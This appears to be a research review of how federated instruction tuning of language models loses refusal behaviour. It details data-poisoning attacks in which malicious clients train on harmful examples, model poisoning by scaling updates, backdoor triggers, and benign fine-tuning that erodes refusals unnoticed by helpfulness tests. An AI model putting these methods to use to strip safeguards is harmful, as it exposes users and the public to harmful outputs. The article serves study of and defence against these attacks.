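# Safety degradation in federated instruction tuning of large language models

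## How federated instruction tuning works and how refusal is measured

In federated instruction tuning, several parties train one language model to follow instructions while each keeps its training data to itself. These parties, called clients, may be people's phones, hospitals or companies. A central server sends the clients a copy of the current model, the clients train it on their own examples, and the server merges the results into one global model. The wider technique, federated learning, dates from 2016. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *TechDispatch #1/2025* (2025) described it as a promising approach that lowers privacy risks because the raw data stay where they are.

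Hospitals and banks are the usual examples of organizations that might want federated instruction tuning, since privacy rules keep them from pooling patient records or transactions. *Simple Yet Effective* (2025) gives both examples and adds that research on federated language models nearly always involves fine-tuning an existing model. Pre-training mostly uses public text, which needs no privacy protection, and would require the parties to send enormous models back and forth.

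This privacy also prevents the server from inspecting what a client trained on, which limits its checks. Since 2024, researchers have found that a model trained this way can lose some of its ability to refuse harmful requests, either because some clients deliberately train on bad examples or because honest clients' ordinary data weakens refusal. Their evidence comes from simulations with models of roughly 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, which are small by current standards.

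### Where refusals come from

A language model begins with pre-training, in which it learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a huge body of text. The result continues text well but has no settled habit of answering questions, still less of declining some of them. Instruction tuning supplies the habit. Developers train the model further on pairs of a request and a good answer, and for each pair they adjust the parameters so that the recorded text becomes more probable. Over m examples, training minimises the loss

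L = −(1/m) Σ log P(token | all earlier tokens)

where the sum runs over every token of every example. Nothing in this formula concerns safety. If the answers in the data decline harmful requests, the model learns to decline them, and if the answers comply, it learns to comply.

Developers usually add training on values. *On the Evolution of Federated Post-Training Large Language Models* (2025) describes instruction tuning as the kind of supervised training described above combined with "value alignment". The best-known technique for value alignment is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains the model on people's preferences between answers. A variant uses an AI system's preferences instead. Refusal is therefore a trained tendency. It depends on the same parameters as the rest of the model's behavior, and later training can shift it.

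Two early studies began with different kinds of model, so "losing" refusal means something slightly different in each. Li, Ngai and colleagues (2024), in *PEFT-as-an-Attack! Jailbreaking Language Models during Federated Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, took four chat models that already had safety training, among them LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, and examined whether federated training eroded their existing ability to refuse. Ye, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging Safety Attack and Defense in Federated Instruction Tuning*, mainly used the plain pre-trained Llama2-7B, which had to learn refusal from the clients' own data, so they measured the loss against a comparable run without malicious clients.

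### One round of training

In each round of training, the server chooses which clients will take part and sends them the current global parameters. Ye and colleagues simulated ten clients and drew three at random for each of 100 rounds, while Li and colleagues used all fifteen of their clients in each of 25 rounds. Each chosen client trains its copy of the model on its own examples for a fixed number of steps (10 in the first study, 50 in the second). It then subtracts the parameters it received from the parameters it ended with and sends the server only the difference, which is called its update.

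To combine the updates, the server normally uses federated averaging, or FedAvg, which weights each client by how much data it has:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ + Σₖ (nₖ / n) Δₖ

Here θₜ is the global model's parameters at round t, Δₖ is the update from client k, nₖ is that client's number of examples, and n is the total number of examples over all clients in the round. Ye and colleagues write the rule as a weighted average of the clients' whole models, which is equivalent because every client starts from the same θₜ and the weights add up to one.

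Take a single parameter whose current value is 2.00, and three clients of different sizes:

| Client | Examples | Weight | Update | Weight × update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic | 100 | 0.1 | +0.40 | +0.04 |
| Small hospital | 300 | 0.3 | −0.20 | −0.06 |
| Large hospital | 600 | 0.6 | +0.10 | +0.06 |

The last column sums to +0.04, so the parameter moves to 2.04. The clinic proposed the largest change, but little of it was applied because the clinic's weight was small. If the server had weighted the clients equally, the parameter would have moved to 2.10. The server repeats this calculation for every trainable parameter, and the next round starts from the updated values. The weights depend on how many examples each client has, not on what the examples contain.

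### LoRA adapters and the averaging mismatch

Few clients can train all the parameters of a 7-billion-parameter model, or send them over a network every round. Most experiments therefore use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes each large weight matrix W and adds a trainable correction BA to it. Clients and the server send each other only the matrices A and B, known as the adapter. If W has d rows and d columns, B is a d × r matrix and A is an r × d matrix, with r much smaller than d. For d = 4,096 and r = 32, A and B together have about 262,000 parameters, 1.6% of the 16.8 million in W. Li and colleagues trained 40 million of LLaMA-2-7B-Chat's 6.8 billion parameters, or 0.59%.

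LoRA makes the merging step less exact. FedAvg averages the entries of B and the entries of A separately, but the model uses their product, and a product of averages generally differs from an average of products. Shrink the matrices to single numbers and let one client return B = 1, A = 2 and another B = 3, A = 4:

(1×2 + 3×4)/2 = 7, but (1+3)/2 × (2+4)/2 = 6

The gap arises because multiplying the two averages pairs one client's B with the other client's A, as Jeon, Her and colleagues (2026) explain in *FedPA-LoRA*. In an extreme case, one client returns B and A values of (1, 1) and the other returns (−1, −1). Both products are 1, so the clients have made the same change to the model, but averaging B and A separately gives 0. This case is unlikely because clients normally start each round from the same B and A.

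Several methods address this mismatch, each with a drawback. FlexLoRA, one of the methods that Jeon and colleagues review, averages the products and then compresses the result back to a small pair of matrices, but the new pair may differ greatly from the matrices the clients had been training. FFA-LoRA freezes A and trains only B, which makes averaging exact but the adapter less flexible. Jeon and colleagues' own method lets clients keep their local matrices from round to round and pulls the products toward a shared reference. They tested it on language understanding and generation, not on harmful requests, so their results don't show whether the mismatch by itself affects refusal. The update formula in Li and colleagues' study averages the adapter parameters directly, so it doesn't correct the mismatch.

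### Three kinds of training example

What a client's update does to refusal depends on its examples. Ye and colleagues sort these by the request and the answer together.

- A *neutral example* pairs a harmless request with a useful answer. Someone asks how often to water basil, and the answer is to wait until the top of the soil feels dry.
- A *refusal example* pairs a harmful request with an answer that declines it. Someone asks how to read a flatmate's private messages without her noticing, and the answer declines and suggests talking to her.
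- A *harmful example* pairs that same request about the flatmate with working instructions for getting into her phone.

Ye and colleagues call neutral examples "normal", refusal examples "aligned" and harmful examples "unaligned", though in places they count neutral examples as aligned too. In the ideal case they describe, every client holds only neutral and refusal examples. Harmful examples are easy to find. Both early studies took them from BeaverTails, a public dataset of question-and-answer pairs that people labelled as safe or unsafe to help developers make models safer.

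The scheme has no name for the fourth combination, a harmless request paired with a refusal. Training on many such pairs would make a model refuse more often and help its users less, but its scores on the usual safety metrics would improve.

### Measuring refusal and helpfulness

Researchers test refusal by giving the trained model a fixed list of harmful requests and judging each answer. Ye and colleagues take their requests from AdvBench, a common benchmark of harmful instructions. Li and colleagues combine AdvBench with a second benchmark, JailbreakBench. Studies differ more in how they judge the answers than in which requests they use.

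The simplest way to measure refusal is to search each answer for stock phrases such as "I cannot" or "I'm sorry". Ye and colleagues call this measure Rule and use it to compute a safety rate, the percentage of answers that contain a refusal phrase. Rule takes little compute and is easy to reproduce, but it checks only the wording. An answer that apologizes and then gives the requested instructions therefore counts as safe, while a refusal in unusual words counts as unsafe.

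MD-Judge is a language model trained to classify a request and its answer together as safe or unsafe, so the safety rate it produces depends on their content. However, its mistakes are harder to predict than those of a phrase list. It is also not designed to penalise an answer that is harmless only because it is useless.

Ye and colleagues' third safety measure is the score from a reward model, which is trained to predict how a person would rate an answer. Higher scores are better, but they are not percentages and have no natural pass mark. A person's rating may also reflect how well an answer reads, so the score can mix quality with safety.

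These measures can disagree about the same model. Ye and colleagues trained models without any malicious clients on two collections of real chatbot conversations, LMSYS-Chat and WildChat, and obtained these scores:

| Clients' data | Rule (%) | MD-Judge (%) | Reward model | MT-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS-Chat | 82.88 | 66.15 | −1.72 | 4.19 |
| WildChat | 79.04 | 43.27 | −1.63 | 4.75 |

The two models score nearly the same on Rule. The WildChat model is 23 points less safe on MD-Judge but slightly better on the reward model. The gap between its Rule and MD-Judge scores means that at least 36% of all its answers contained a refusal phrase and yet MD-Judge classified them as unsafe. Some of these classifications may be wrong, but a result based on Rule alone still deserves caution, and a change of a few points on any one measure means little unless the others change in the same direction.

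Li and colleagues instead report an attack success rate, the percentage of harmful requests that get a harmful answer, with an OpenAI model as the judge. A higher attack success rate is worse, whereas a higher safety rate is better. The two would add up to 100% if the requests and the judge were the same, but the studies use different judges, so their results can't be converted this way. The name can also mislead, because a model may give harmful answers when nobody has attacked it. MD-Judge, for example, rated 57% of the answers from the unattacked WildChat model as unsafe. An attack success rate therefore needs to be compared with a baseline from the same model without malicious clients.

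A model that refused everything would score perfectly on safety, so researchers also measure usefulness. Ye and colleagues use MT-Bench, a set of general questions on which a strong language model grades the answers out of ten. Each question has a follow-up turn, but they grade only the first turn and so call the score MT-1. This score can miss a loss of skill in longer conversations or specialist fields. It also detects excessive caution poorly, because few of the questions sound alarming enough to trigger a mistaken refusal. Li and colleagues measure accuracy on the task the clients are training for, either medical exam questions (MedQA) or mathematics problems (MetaMathQA). That is closer to what a hospital would care about, but it doesn't measure general helpfulness.

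Both studies train on single exchanges. Their safety scores do not cover a user who works toward a harmful answer over several turns.

### Who uses federated tuning in practice

The largest documented deployment is in Gboard, Google's Android keyboard, and involves small language models for tasks such as predicting the next word. Google trains them on what people type, and Xu and Zhang (2025) state in *Synthetic and federated* that every Gboard production language model trained on user data uses federated learning. They write that training large models on phones "stresses current federated learning systems", so for features such as proofreading Google tunes a large model on synthetic text that small federated models help select.

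Google has since moved most of the computation off the phone. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which phones upload encrypted training data and secured hardware on the server does the training without letting the operator read the data. The system had so far trained models of up to 10 million parameters. The models in the refusal experiments are several hundred times larger and, unlike a model that only suggests the next word, have refusals that training can weaken.

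Three US nuclear weapons laboratories, Sandia, Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore, built a prototype named Chandler that exchanges and averages model weights while keeping each laboratory's data on site (Sandia Lab News, *Three national security laboratories, one AI model*). *Federated LLM Training Across NNSA Labs* (Carlson, 2026) reports that by August 2026 the laboratories had finished federated runs with Llama models of 1 and 8 billion parameters and were working on one of 70 billion. Those runs were continued pre-training on scientific papers. The laboratories were still evaluating supervised fine-tuning, the step that corresponds to instruction tuning.

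Elsewhere in industry, federated learning is used mostly for other purposes. NVIDIA's *Industry Use Cases* lists organisations that use or have tried the company's federated learning software. It covers fraud detection, drug discovery and medical imaging, and only the entry for the three laboratories mentions a language model. In *Toward Federated Large Language Models in Medicine*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) used LoRA to tune 8-billion-parameter models to extract diagnoses, drugs and test results from clinical notes. Sending only the adapters cut communication by 98.5% compared with full fine-tuning. This was a research study that used existing datasets to represent the separate hospitals.

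The accounts from Google and the three laboratories describe neither a loss of refusal nor a test for one, so it is unknown whether any deployed system has had such a loss.

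## How malicious clients weaken refusal

A client can damage the global model's refusals while following every step of the training procedure. It only has to train on harmful examples and send the server the resulting update. Ye and colleagues described this attack in June 2024. They added a second model and runs with different numbers of attackers for the final version, which appeared at the ICLR conference in 2025.

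### What the attacker controls

Ye and colleagues treat each attacker as one client. The attacker wants a global model that complies with harmful requests but otherwise behaves normally. The attacker may train on any data but acts like an honest client in every other respect. It needs no knowledge of the other clients' data and no access to the server.

An attack through a client's training data is called data poisoning. In model poisoning, the attacker edits the update itself, for instance by multiplying it by ten so that it dominates the average. The experiments on refusal don't test model poisoning, so they may understate what a determined attacker could do. Ye and colleagues also give every client the same number of examples. FedAvg weights clients by how many examples they have, so a malicious client with ten times as many as another would have ten times the weight.

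*PEFT-as-an-Attack!* (Li and colleagues, November 2024) gives the attacker the same powers, and also assumes that the server and most clients are honest and that nobody can alter the frozen parameters underneath the adapter. Its malicious clients are ones that an adversary has manipulated. How realistic this is depends on the size of the federation. If three hospitals train a model together, one compromised hospital is a third of the clients, whereas an attacker would need to compromise 100,000 of a million phones to control a tenth.

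Harmful examples are easy to obtain. Ye and colleagues took one set from the BeaverTails dataset and generated the other, MaliciousGen, with Mistral-7B-Instruct, an ordinary open model. Sets generated with two other open models did almost as much damage.

### Results with a model that had no safety training

In the main experiments with Llama2-7B, three of the ten clients were malicious, and the server drew three clients at random in each of the 100 rounds. Every client held 500 examples, which for the seven honest clients were conversations from either LMSYS-Chat or WildChat. Ye and colleagues compared the resulting models with models trained without malicious clients:

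| Honest clients' data | Malicious clients' data | Rule (%) | MD-Judge (%) | Reward model | MT-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS-Chat | none | 82.88 | 66.15 | −1.72 | 4.19 |
| LMSYS-Chat | BeaverTails | 49.81 | 25.96 | −2.97 | 4.14 |
| LMSYS-Chat | MaliciousGen | 43.27 | 11.35 | −3.62 | 4.19 |
| WildChat | none | 79.04 | 43.27 | −1.63 | 4.75 |
| WildChat | BeaverTails | 38.65 | 12.31 | −2.73 | 4.54 |
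| WildChat | MaliciousGen | 30.58 | 5.78 | −3.03 | 4.40 |

All three safety measures fell in all four attacks, and the generated examples in MaliciousGen did more damage than BeaverTails each time. With LMSYS-Chat and MaliciousGen, the share of answers that MD-Judge rated safe fell from about two in three to one in nine.

For LMSYS-Chat with MaliciousGen, the paper's text gives drops of 37.50 points on Rule and 52.50 on MD-Judge, but the table gives 39.61 and 54.80. The 70% reduction in the safety rate given in the abstract is larger than any percentage-point drop in the tables. It may be a relative figure, since MD-Judge scores lost between 61% and 87% of their starting value.

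General helpfulness hardly changed. The MT-1 score stayed at 4.19 in the most damaging LMSYS-Chat run. With WildChat it fell from 4.75 to as low as 4.40, but scores without attackers also ranged from 4.36 to 4.75, depending on how the server combined updates. Helpfulness tests alone would probably not have revealed the loss of safety. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) also warns that standard task scores may not reveal a loss of safety after fine-tuning outside federated learning.

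The attack also worked when the honest clients had a specialist task. In one experiment, each honest client's data was half programming exercises and half LMSYS-Chat. Three malicious clients with MaliciousGen lowered the MD-Judge score from 42.12 to 7.50. The model's success rate on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, fell from 17.07% to 14.63%, a difference of four problems.

The June 2024 version tested only Llama2 and listed this as a limitation. The final version added Mistral-7B, with honest clients training on LMSYS-Chat and malicious clients on BeaverTails. Mistral-7B's Rule score fell from 89.81 to 45.77, a larger drop than Llama2's, while its MT-1 score fell only from 5.26 to 5.15.

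### How many attackers it takes

Ye and colleagues also varied the number of malicious clients among the ten, though they reported only Rule for these runs. Tao, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Safe-FedLLM*, ran similar experiments on two newer models, Llama3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They kept the same datasets, number of clients and training schedule but used smaller LoRA adapters and shorter texts. The table gives Rule scores from both studies, with WildChat for the honest clients and BeaverTails for the malicious ones:

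| Malicious clients | Llama2-7B | Llama3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 79.04 | 84.81 | 97.31 |
| 1 of 10 | 54.81 | – | – |
| 2 of 10 | 36.15 | 52.50 | 67.12 |
| 3 of 10 | 38.65 | 49.42 | 61.35 |
| 4 of 10 | 34.04 | 42.88 | 49.42 |
| 5 of 10 | – | 37.88 | 39.62 |

For Llama2, one attacker lowered the score more than half as much as four attackers did. Adding a third or fourth attacker barely changed the score. It rose slightly between two and three attackers, although Ye and colleagues describe a decreasing trend. That rise amounts to 13 of the 520 requests in AdvBench and is probably noise.

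The single attacker lowered the final model's score by 24 points, although it took part in only about 30 of the 100 rounds, because the server drew three of the ten clients each round. In the other 70 or so rounds, the server averaged updates from honest clients only. Even three attackers seldom had a majority. Random draws would include two or three of them in only 18% of rounds, and none in about 29%.

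MD-Judge shows a steeper fall for Llama3.1-8B. With LMSYS-Chat and BeaverTails, its score fell from 75.77 without attackers to 20.77 with two of ten clients malicious, and to 7.69 with five. Qwen2.5-7B's score fell less with two attackers, from 96.15 to 66.92, but dropped to 24.42 with five. Tao and colleagues built on the earlier study's code and data, so their results extend the finding to newer models but don't test it on different data.

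A larger federation offered no protection when the malicious share stayed at 30%. Ye and colleagues repeated the attack with 50 and 100 clients, of which 15 and 30 were malicious:

| Clients | MD-Judge without attack (%) | MD-Judge with attack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 55.96 | 11.35 |
| 100 | 54.62 | 9.42 |

MT-1 fell by about 0.3 in both cases. These runs don't show what three attackers could do among 100 clients, which would be a more natural test of whether having more clients helps.

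### Results with models that already refused

Li and colleagues attacked four safety-trained chat models: LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, LLaMA-3.2-3B-Instruct, Phi-3.5-Mini-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Up to five of the 15 clients were malicious and trained on unsafe pairs from BeaverTails, while the honest clients trained on medical exam questions or mathematics problems.

The study compared three methods that train only a small share of a model's parameters. LoRA trains 0.59% of the parameters in LLaMA-2-7B-Chat. (IA)³, which learns vectors that rescale some of the values passing through the model, trains 0.009%. The third method retrains only the normalization layers, which keep those values within a steady range and make up 0.004% of the parameters.

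Before training, every model had an attack success rate below 4%. Li and colleagues report that the rate rose with all three methods when malicious clients took part, with one attacker as well as with five. With LoRA, it passed 70% by round 20 in most cases. With the two methods that train fewer parameters, it usually ended between 40% and 60%, so an attacker can undo much of a model's safety training by changing a few hundred thousand of its billions of parameters.

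Choosing a smaller adapter therefore reduces the damage but doesn't prevent it. It also loses some of the benefit of training. Without attackers, LoRA improved accuracy on the medical questions for all four models, whereas the smaller methods raised it in some cases and lowered it in others.

The most detailed figures are for Phi-3.5-Mini-Instruct with LoRA, after 20 rounds with 12 honest and three malicious clients. The table gives attack success rates on the two sets of harmful requests:

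| Honest clients' data | AdvBench (%) | JailbreakBench (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before any training | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Medical questions | 83.5 | 86.0 |
| Mathematics problems | 49.5 | 36.1 |
| Six clients with each | 77.5 | 77.4 |

The abstract gives a maximum of 80%, slightly below the highest figures here. In the medical run, accuracy on medical questions rose from 56.9% to 64.5% as the refusals disappeared. Hospitals in such a federation would have got the improvement they wanted and might have had no reason to test whether the model still refused harmful requests.

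Malicious clients can also weaken refusal quickly. In a shorter experiment with nine honest and three malicious clients, attack success rates were as high as 57% on AdvBench and 65% on JailbreakBench within the first five rounds.

Li and colleagues' and Ye and colleagues' studies do not show that safety-trained models are easier to corrupt than untrained ones, because their methods differ. Li and colleagues used a learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters, of 0.001, twenty times the initial rate in Ye and colleagues' study. The studies also used different judges and honest data, and clients took part at different rates.

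### Failing to acquire refusal and losing it

The two studies measure different kinds of harm. Llama2-7B, a base model, rarely refused harmful requests even before Ye and colleagues began training it. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) states that pre-trained models do not refuse such requests by default, and *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) reports refusal rates near zero for the base models in its experiments.

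In Ye and colleagues' runs without attackers, the model learned to refuse from the clients' chat logs, which include some conversations where a chatbot declined a request. An experiment that replaced half of the LMSYS-Chat data with programming exercises supports this account. Without an attack, the MD-Judge score was 42.12, compared with 66.15 for the full chat data.

The fall from 66.15 to 11.35 is therefore a difference between two separately trained models, one that learned a good deal of refusal and one that learned little. The result matters most to an organization that starts from a pre-trained model and relies on its clients to teach the model to refuse. According to *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025), research on safety in federated learning typically assumes that clients do this.

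Training made Li and colleagues' models less likely to refuse harmful requests. Phi-3.5-Mini-Instruct gave harmful answers to 1.3% of the AdvBench requests before training and to 83.5% afterwards. This is the relevant result for a group of hospitals that downloads a finished chat model and adapts it for their own work. The weakness also appears in models that a single organization trains, without federated learning. *Adaptive Defense against Harmful Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2025) describes how even a small fraction of harmful data can make a fine-tuned model stop refusing.

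*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* studied a pattern in chat models' internal activity that controls whether they refuse. Harmful requests produce a similar pattern in the corresponding pre-trained models, even though those models don't refuse. Safety training therefore seems to teach models to refuse requests they already distinguish as harmful, which may be why it can work with few examples. *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* gave each client 500 examples, of which only 3% concerned safety, and the trained model scored 95 on MD-Judge.

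Some newer models that aren't labeled as chat models may also refuse more than expected before federated tuning begins. Tao and colleagues trained Llama3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on the same WildChat data without attackers and obtained MD-Judge scores of about 54 and 95. Neither name has the "Instruct" suffix used for chat models in these families. Since the data were the same, most of the gap must come from the models themselves. When attackers were added, Qwen2.5-7B probably lost refusals it already had, while Llama3.1-8B mostly failed to learn them. That would be consistent with Qwen's slower decline as the number of attackers grew.

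### Why a minority is enough

Training on neutral examples has little direct effect on how the model answers harmful requests, and it may even weaken refusal slightly. Ye and colleagues point out that neutral and harmful examples both train the model to answer directly and in detail. Honest clients with neutral data therefore do little to oppose a malicious client, however many of them there are.

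A single round shows what this means for the average. Suppose that one number measures the model's tendency to refuse, and that the server averages three clients of equal size. The figures are invented for illustration:

| Honest clients' data | Honest client 1 | Honest client 2 | Malicious client | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral examples only | 0 | 0 | −3 | −1 |
| Neutral and a few refusal examples | +0.3 | +0.3 | −3 | −0.8 |
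| Many refusal examples | +1.5 | +1.5 | −3 | 0 |

In the first row, averaging shrinks the harmful change to a third of its size, but nothing cancels what remains. Ten such rounds would lower the number by 10. Extra honest clients with neutral data would slow the decline without stopping it. Only refusal examples can cancel the change, and in the last row the honest clients have enough of them to do so.

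Zhao, Hu and Liu (2026), in *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective*, describe a similar build-up for hidden triggers, words that switch on a behavior an attacker has planted. They treat an affected client's update as the sum of a change for the main task, a change toward the planted behavior and random noise. The changes toward the planted behavior point in much the same direction across clients, so they add up, while the random noise partly cancels out. If harmful examples work the same way, it makes sense that 30 attackers among 100 clients did as much damage as three among ten.

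According to Zhao and colleagues, the change per round grows early in training, peaks and then shrinks, because a model that has learned the behavior has little left to learn from the malicious clients' examples. Refusal examples, by contrast, produce larger corrections as the attack weakens refusal, because the model's loss on them rises.

A toy calculation shows where the two effects would balance. Let p be the probability that the model refuses a harmful request, R the number of refusal examples across all clients and H the number of harmful examples. Under the usual training loss, each refusal example raises the log-odds of refusing in proportion to 1 − p, and each harmful example lowers them in proportion to p. The changes balance when

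R(1 − p) = Hp, which gives p = R / (R + H)

Neutral examples don't appear in the formula. The honest clients' majority matters only through the refusal examples they hold.

This helps answer the objection that real chat logs contain refusals. *RAW* (2026) labels refusals message by message in LMSYS-Chat and WildChat to study how users react to them. *Cannot or Should Not?* (2024) states that refusals in instruction data greatly affect a model's safety behavior, and the models trained on chat logs without attackers did learn to refuse. The honest clients in those experiments must therefore have counteracted the attackers to some extent.

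The formula suggests why that opposition was too weak. If 3% of each honest client's 500 examples are refusals, each client has 15. Without attackers, the ten clients have 150 refusal examples and no harmful ones, so p approaches 100%. Replacing one honest client with an attacker leaves 135 refusal examples against 500 harmful ones, and p falls to 21%. With two attackers, p is 11%. With three, it is 7%, because harmful examples outnumber refusals by more than 14 to one even though seven of the ten clients are honest.

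The measured scores follow the same general pattern, dropping steeply with the first attackers and changing much less as more are added, but they fall less far than the formula predicts. Training stops before the two effects balance, and a real model can refuse requests on one topic while answering those on another. Rule also counts harmful answers as refusals if they include an apology.

A model should be safer under the same attack if the honest data contains more refusals, and the results are consistent with this. Under attack by BeaverTails clients, the MD-Judge score was 25.96 with LMSYS-Chat but 12.31 with WildChat, which had also led to less refusal without an attack. Under attack by MaliciousGen clients, it was 11.35 with full LMSYS-Chat data and 7.50 when half of that data was programming exercises. The second difference is small, and these datasets differ in more than their refusals.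 Neither Ye and colleagues nor Li and colleagues ran the cleaner test of holding the attackers fixed and varying only the number of refusal examples.

Attackers may instead do damage mainly by taking the places of honest clients who would have supplied refusals. *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* reports a mild version of this effect. Its malicious clients trained the model to refuse a harmless topic, and when they made up 20% of the federation, general safety declined slightly because less safety data remained. The loss of honest clients can explain only part of the decline in Ye and colleagues' study. Removing half of the LMSYS-Chat data lowered the MD-Judge score by 24 points, while replacing three of ten clients with attackers lowered it by up to 55.

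The honest clients in Li and colleagues' experiments had no refusal examples, so the formula predicts that refusal will disappear if training continues long enough. Refusal nearly disappeared in the medical runs, and when the attackers left partway through an experiment, further training by honest clients did not restore it. The mathematics run fits the prediction less well, with attack success rates of only 36% to 50%, possibly because the model had become worse at everything except mathematics. Its accuracy on medical questions fell from 56.9% to 26.2%, and a model this degraded may fail to give an answer that a judge would recognize as harmful, even when it does not refuse.

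## How honest clients weaken refusal without meaning to

Training on data that has nothing to do with safety, such as the medical questions in Li and colleagues' experiments, may still make a model more willing to answer harmful requests. An honest client's data may also contain harmful examples that the client never noticed, for instance in old chat logs. The client can remove harmful examples once they are identified, but neutral data contains nothing obvious to remove. Experiments clearly show that unnoticed harmful examples weaken refusal, while the evidence that neutral data does so comes mostly from models that one organization trained alone.

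### Harmless fine-tuning by a single organization

The concern dates from 2023, when Qi, Zeng and colleagues published *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* According to *Unforgotten Safety* (2025), their work showed that fine-tuning on data with no explicitly harmful content can make a safety-trained model less safe. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) cites Qi and colleagues, among others, for the claim that as few as 100 harmless examples can severely damage a model's safety, and adds that such examples can get past the toxicity filters that catch openly harmful ones.

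Training on narrow tasks can weaken refusal. In *Unforgotten Safety*, attack success rates for Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B rose after training on school mathematics, sentence sentiment and code, and rose further when the data also contained harmful examples. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reviews earlier work in which training on long written reasoning increased safety risks even more. It also describes an attempt to find the harmless examples that damage safety most, which tended to be formatted as lists, bullet points or mathematics.

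Other recent studies found much smaller effects. *Safety Offset Learning* (Wang, Hu et al., 2026) used a language model to score answers to AdvBench requests from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (explicit harmful help). Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct averaged 1.01 before training and 1.00 after training on 100 ordinary instruction examples. In a larger comparison of three chat models, scores were between 1.00 and 1.13 after training on ordinary data and above 4.5 after training on openly harmful data. In *AsFT* (Yang, Zhang et al., 2026), Llama-2-7B-Chat gave unsafe answers to only 2.4% of malicious requests after training on 1,000 harmless examples.

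Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, found large changes, but not always toward compliance. They generated 1,000 harmless request-and-answer pairs, checked by hand that none touched on safety, and translated them into eight languages. They then trained six chat models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on each language separately and measured the percentage of harmful requests each model answered in SORRY-Bench, which contains 440 such requests on 44 topics. The table shows three of the models after training and testing in English. The two right-hand columns differ in the weight given to the LoRA adapter's correction.

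| Model | Before training (%) | Weaker LoRA scaling (%) | Stronger LoRA scaling (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 30.2 | 44.1 | 65.5 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 34.5 | 35.0 | 38.4 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 83.2 | 66.8 | 69.8 |

The same harmless data more than doubled compliance with harmful requests in Gemma, hardly changed it in Llama and reduced it in Qwen. Qwen probably did not become safer, because it also began to answer fewer harmless requests, which Hawkins and colleagues read as a sign of general degradation. It also had little refusal to lose, since it answered 83% of the harmful requests before training.

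The effect of training also depended on language. Gemma-3-4B barely changed on the English test after training in English, but after training in Portuguese it answered four times as many harmful requests in Portuguese as before. If clients write in several languages, a server that tests only in English could therefore miss a loss of refusal in another language.

Model size doesn't fully explain why the studies disagree. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct barely changed in Wang and colleagues' experiment, but when Hawkins and colleagues trained the same model, it complied more often on the English test, even with the weaker scaling. The choice of test may account for part of the difference. AdvBench consists of blunt requests that chat models firmly refuse, so a model could keep refusing them while becoming laxer on SORRY-Bench's wider range of topics. The two studies also used different data and scored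 answers differently.

### Why harmless training can weaken refusal

Researchers have proposed several explanations, and more than one may be right. *Unforgotten Safety* treats weakened refusal as catastrophic forgetting, in which training on a new task overwrites parameters that an older behavior depends on. If none of the new examples involves a refusal, the training loss doesn't penalize the model for ceasing to refuse. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) mentions two related ideas from earlier work, that safety training may be brittle or that the original model may resist it. On the second view, fine-tuning would let a model slip back toward its behavior before safety training.

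Forgetting explains how data unrelated to safety can do harm, but it explains less well why the harm depends so much on the model and the data. It also suggests that the loss of refusal should grow as training continues, yet Hawkins and colleagues found that three passes through the data usually gave about the same compliance on the English test as one. Five passes often reduced compliance to zero, apparently because the models had stopped working properly. Across the six models, changes in compliance had no consistent relation to changes on a general knowledge test, so refusal was not simply declining along with general ability.

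Another explanation is that the model learns from the direct answers in neutral examples to comply more generally, even with requests it would once have refused. *DataShield* (2026) describes this in terms of a "compliance direction" in the model's internal activity, and measures how far training examples shift the model relative to that direction.

Wang and colleagues tested the idea most directly. They reworded harmless requests so that a chat model tended to refuse them, kept the original harmless answers and trained the model on the result. In one experiment they made four versions of the same 100 requests, which differed in how often Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refused them before training:

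| Requests refused before training (%) | AdvBench harm score after training (1 to 5) |
|---|---|
| 6 | 1.07 |
| 18 | 1.62 |
| 49 | 1.72 |
| 88 | 2.03 |

The answers, the number of examples and the length of training were the same in all four runs. The more often training replaced a refusal with an answer, the more the model complied with harmful requests it had not seen in training. Each result comes from a single run, but the order is consistent. After a longer run with more examples of this kind, the model's AdvBench score reached 2.82, compared with 1.13 for ordinary data and 4.64 for openly harmful data.

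This may be why ordinary data had so little effect in the same study. A chat model already answers nearly every ordinary request, so training on the answers seldom overrides a refusal. The habit of answering also failed to spread when the refused requests shared an obvious surface feature. The model could then learn an exception for those requests and keep its other refusals.

Some honest clients may hold data that has the same effect as Wang and colleagues' reworded requests. For example, a poisons unit answers questions about lethal doses, and a company's security team discusses how malware behaves. A cautious model might refuse many of these questions, even though answering them is appropriate in context. Nobody in these studies trained a model on such records, so how much damage that training would do is unknown.

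Yang and colleagues picture the safe settings of a model's parameters as a narrow basin. They find its long axis by subtracting the parameters of a model without safety training from those of its safety-trained version, and they call the difference the alignment direction. Moving the parameters some distance along this direction leaves refusals mostly intact, while a much smaller move in the harmful direction destroys them. Fine-tuning on a new task could push a model out of the basin by accident.

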